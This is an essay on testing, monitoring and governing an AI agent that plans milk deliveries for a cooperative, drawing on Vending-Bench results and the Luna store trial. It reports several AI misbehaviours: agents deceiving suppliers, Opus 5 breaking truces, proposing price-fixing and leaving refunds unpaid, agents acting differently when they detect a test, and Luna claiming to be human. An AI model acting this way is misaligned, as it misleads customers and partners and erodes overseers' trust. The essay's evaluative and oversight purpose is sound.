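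The results for Opus 5, from July, are the most detailed. In the Arena, it competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which ones. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about 7,400 dollars, Opus 5 with 7,000 and Kimi K3 with 3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. At one point it recognised that fixing prices could violate American competition law, but it later proposed price floors and dividing up the products. (The article also ties the 11,182 dollars to the Arena, but Opus 5 earned that when running alone.)

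TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid a total of 8.54 dollars in refunds over six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid 655 dollars and still made more money. In one run, Opus 5 noted that it could save money and effort by leaving refund requests unanswered, since it saw no clear penalty for doing so. Matching GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds would have cost Opus 5 about 108 dollars more per run, less than 2% of its final balance.

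### Does bad conduct pay?

GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while refunding its customers, so the results don't show that an agent has to cheat to make money. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but Andon Labs suspects that memory problems reduced its earnings. At its highest setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens (the units of text a model works through), so it had to compress its notes more than twice as often and probably forgot more. At a lower setting it earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7.

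High earnings don't require good conduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived suppliers, including GPT-6 Sol, which won three of their four Arena games. With only five or six solo runs per model, small gaps in earnings mean little. For example, Opus 5 led Opus 4.7 by 245 dollars, but Andon Labs gives Opus 5's average a margin of about 2,100 dollars either way.

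These results may not predict what the same models would do at a real dairy. The instruction mentions only money, and few employers would instruct a new purchasing manager that way. TechRepublic cites another benchmark in which a clear instruction not to coerce people reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. The models may also recognise the simulation. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in one. A model that recognises a test could behave worse, because a simulated supplier loses nothing, or better, because the model expects someone to read the logs.

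Shorter tests have a different weakness, because they can miss harm that an agent does while pursuing an ordinary goal. Anthropic found that Opus 5 usually responded harmlessly to single harmful requests. This is compatible with the vending results, since nobody in that simulation asked Opus 5 to do anything harmful. It was given a target and a year to find ways of reaching it. The dairy's optimiser has a similar instruction, to maximise margin, but it can only choose numbers of crates, so it cannot lie to anyone. A language model that negotiates with hauliers for the dairy would need its own long simulation, with a rule on honesty and a count of simulated villagers' losses.

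### When a small error changes the plan

*Sensitivity analysis* means changing the inputs slightly and seeing whether the choice changes. Plan A overtakes plan B once about 0.007 of weight moves from access to income. Moving 0.01, which makes the mean weights 0.31, 0.39 and 0.30, puts plan A ahead by 0.507 to 0.503. People dividing 100 points among three values are not accurate to within one point. If the error in moving weight between access and income is equally likely to be anything up to 0.05 in either direction, plan B wins only 57% of the time.

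Errors in the scores could also change which plan ranks first. Plan B would lose its lead if it delivered five fewer crates to the villages or if its margin were about 670 euros lower.

Small errors in the weights don't change either group's own preference, because the members clearly prefer plan A and the villagers clearly prefer plan B. The averaged result is fragile because these strong preferences nearly cancel out. Better interviews are therefore unlikely to help much, and the cooperative would do better to treat the two plans as tied and ask people to choose. If it lets the agent choose, it could require a new plan to lead by a clear margin before replacing the current one. Otherwise, the villages could receive 180 crates one week and 40 the next because of small changes in the data.

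By contrast, under the board's actual compromise, which guarantees half of each village's demand and keeps 80 crates in reserve, the programme selects plan C whether the chain pays 50 euros a crate above cost or five. If somebody sets a village's minimum one crate too low, the village gets one crate less rather than a hundred less. This is a practical reason to prefer limits to weights when the weights are uncertain.

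A plan can stay the same when the facts change and still serve a group badly. Suppose Village Two needs 100 crates a week rather than the assumed 80. Its minimum stays at 40 crates, the plan doesn't change, and the village gets 40% of what it needs instead of half. Anyone looking only for changes in the plan would call this result robust. The developer should also check how each group fares when the assumed facts are wrong. The analysis should be repeated with other definitions of access and other ways of combining the groups' views, because earlier changes of that kind also altered the choice.

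### Letting the agent out in stages

Simulated customers do only what somebody programmed them to do or what another model generates. A *staged release* gives an agent real control a little at a time. The dairy's agent could first write plans for eight weeks while the dispatcher makes the decisions, and the team could investigate every difference between the two. The agent could then manage one delivery route, and later the whole week. The board should decide beforehand what would justify each step and what would reverse it, because a manager who has paid for the software will find it easy to excuse a bad month.

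Anthropic and Andon Labs also moved from a simulated vending business to a small real one in Anthropic's office. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the office agent at first lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into steep discounts. Futurism describes a trial in a newspaper's offices, where an agent with 1,000 dollars bought a PlayStation, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. Andon Labs used what it learned from real machines to make its simulation harder, adding dishonest suppliers and late deliveries to the current version.

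In these trials, the losses fell mainly on companies that had chosen to take part. A trial at the dairy would put the risk on a village, so the cooperative should ask the village first and keep a spare lorry and some milk ready. It also shouldn't start with Village Two just because mistakes there would harm the cooperative least. While a dispatcher still makes the decisions, the cooperative can't see how people respond to the agent's plans, so complaints may begin only when the agent takes over.

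### A dismissal at Andon Market

Andon Labs has since opened a shop in San Francisco, on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It gave an agent called Luna, which runs on a Claude model, $100,000 and a credit card. Observer reports that Luna's job was to run the shop and manage its two human employees.

In August 2026, an employee managed by the AI agent Luna lost their job after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, calls this the first known case of an AI manager firing someone. But Bernama's *AI Store Manager Recommends Firing 1st Human Employee In San Francisco* (2026) reports that Luna recommended the dismissal after Andon Labs prompted it to look up its attendance policy and reconsider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna had written the policy months earlier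 but hadn't acted on it. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* adds that Luna had forgotten the policy.

Luna wrote the rule and recommended the dismissal, but people at Andon Labs chose when to raise the matter and how to put the question, so it is hard to say who made this decision. They may have been right to raise it, as few shops would accept 17 late arrivals. But a log that recorded only "agent recommended dismissal" would omit their part, so the dairy should record who prompted each important decision as well as what the agent concluded.

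The OECD entry also shows that a short incident report can be unreliable. Its headline links the dismissal to the shop's financial losses, but its AI-generated summary attributes the losses to the whole experiment.

The case also bears on revising an agent's values, because suddenly enforcing an old rule affects people much as a new rule would and calls for the same warning. An employee who has arrived late for months without consequences may reasonably think that nobody cares about the rule. According to Fortune (2026), the shop's workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so at least a company is accountable for how it treats them. The dairy's drivers should likewise have a person to appeal to if the agent recommends cutting their routes.

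### What a test can change

A test result can send the cooperative back to any of its earlier decisions.

| Finding | Decision to revisit |
|---|---|
| A plan breaks a village's minimum | How the developer built the limit into the planner |
| The access score rises, but more customers leave the shop without milk | How the cooperative measures access |
| Complaints come from people who are on nobody's list | Who has standing |
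| A shift of 0.01 in the weights changes the plan | The weights, or the choice to use weights at all |
| The plan does what the board intended, and the farmers still object | The priorities themselves, though the test can't say how to change them |

Suppose the team had failed to interview the cold store's neighbours. Checking plans against requirements would not reveal the omission, because no requirement would cover noise. A month's trial of plan B probably would, because the neighbours would complain. The team would then have a reason to consider adding sleep to its list of values. Testing therefore contributes to choosing values as well as to carrying them out.

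Testing an agent in a simulation doesn't determine which values to judge it by. Under the instruction in Vending-Bench, an agent that keeps refund money does well, and Opus 5's record balance counts as a success. People who call the same behaviour misconduct are applying other values, such as honesty to customers, which they have good reasons to hold but didn't get from the simulation.

The 11 broken truces are harder to judge. If the truces were promises not to undercut a rival, breaking one was dishonest towards the rival but may have meant cheaper drinks for customers. The number of broken truces doesn't settle whether the customers or the promise should come first.

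Seeing a plan's consequences can change how stakeholders judge it. A farmer who supports plan A on paper may change his mind after meeting families who went a month without milk, so it is worth showing stakeholders the results of a trial and asking for their weights again afterwards. But another farmer may see the same families and still think the council should help them. More trials won't necessarily bring the two farmers together, because they may already agree about everything that happened.

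Tests can also distort the choice of values. A team that wants good test results will be tempted to keep values that are easy to measure, such as the number of crates, rather than harder ones like respect.

### Monitoring each group

Once the agent is running, the cooperative should report its effects on each group separately, because averages don't show who bears the burden. Under plan C, 12 of every 20 shifts involve overtime or night work. The rest score would be 0.4 whether the dairy spread these shifts among ten packers or gave them all to three.

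| Group | Something to track | When to hold a review |
|---|---|---|
| Each village | Crates the shop signs for, and customers who leave without milk | Two weeks in a row below half of demand |
| Packers and drivers | Night shifts and overtime per person | Anyone has more than twice the average |
| Members | Weekly margin | Margin too low for the loan repayment |
| Chain | Orders short or late | Three in a month |
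| Neighbours | Lorries before seven in the morning | Any complaint that the dairy hasn't answered in a week |

The thresholds are examples, and each group should help set its own. The team also shouldn't rely on people to report problems. Somebody could phone ten randomly chosen households a month to reach those who have stopped asking the shop for milk.

### Complaints that can change something

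The Vending-Bench Arena had a channel for reporting problems to management. According to TechRepublic, every message received the same noncommittal automatic reply, and nobody ever intervened. The article compares this to companies where staff can report problems but nothing changes as a result.

The dairy needs both complaints, which give the cooperative information, and appeals, which ask somebody to reconsider a decision. If the shopkeeper in Village Two learns from Wednesday's text messages to expect 20 crates, they should be able to appeal before the lorry leaves. The appeal should go to someone who can move crates from the reserve and isn't the manager responsible for the margin. The cooperative should give a reason for its answer and publish how many appeals succeed. If none ever do, either the agent's decisions are remarkably good or appeals aren't being seriously considered.

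The agent shouldn't decide which complaints about itself deserve attention. Opus 5's treatment of refund emails shows what can happen when answering people costs money and ignoring them doesn't. A language model could sort the dairy's messages by subject, as long as a person can see all of them.

Complaints don't represent all stakeholders equally. A village with a retired lawyer may write every week, while night staff on short contracts say nothing. If the agent learned its weights from complaints, it would gradually send milk to whoever complained most. The cooperative should investigate complaints rather than let them set the weights directly.

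### Who may change the weights

Values should change when circumstances do. If a supermarket opened in Village Two, the residents would have another source of milk, and the case for guaranteeing them 40 crates would be weaker. If Village One's only shop then closed, its older residents might need home deliveries, which the current measures don't record.

The cooperative should separate such decisions from routine corrections, because changing a demand figure or a definition can move as much milk as changing a priority.

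| Change | Who makes it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a stock count or a delivery record | Dairy staff | The log shows the old and new figures |
| Changing a demand estimate | The developer | The affected village can see it and object |
| Redefining a measure, such as access | The board, with the groups it concerns | Everyone sees how the new measure ranks real plans, and gives new weights |
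| Changing a weight or minimum | The board | Groups that would lose are heard first, and an outside member can delay the change |
| Suspending a limit in an emergency | The manager on duty | The change expires after a week |

Emergency rules should have an expiry date because they are easy to forget. Each change should also go into the value register with its date and reason.

The agent shouldn't be able to change its own values. Some agents adjust their behaviour while they run, which is useful for things like forecasts and routes, but an agent that could also adjust its weights could easily raise its score that way. Under the mean weights, the best available score is plan B's 0.51. With all the weight on income, plan A would score 0.9, even though it sends Village Two nothing. The agent may suggest a change or report that its limits often conflict, but people should make any changes.

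Changing values too often also causes problems. A shopkeeper can't plan her orders if the guarantee changes every month, and a board under pressure from the chain may use each review to lower the villages' minimum a little. The cooperative could review its values twice a year and hold extra reviews only when one of its thresholds is crossed.

### Testing again after each change

Even a sensible change can cause problems elsewhere. If the board raised each village's minimum from half of demand to three quarters, the villages would need 150 crates instead of 100. With 80 more in reserve, no plan could meet every limit in a week with fewer than 230 crates, up from 180 before the change. The rules for relaxing limits would apply more often, so the developer should retest them too.

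The same applies if a supplier updates the language model. Conduct in Vending-Bench improved from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and then worsened with Fable 5, all within a few months, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer. The dairy should keep the old version available until the new one has passed the same scenarios in the harness it will actually use.

Each serious complaint can become a new test scenario. If the agent misread a message about a school holiday and cut a delivery, developers should test every later version on that message. However, a developer who keeps adjusting the agent until it passes a known set of scenarios may end up with an agent that handles only those. Someone outside the development team should therefore withhold some scenarios from the developer, use them rarely, and replace any that the developer has seen.
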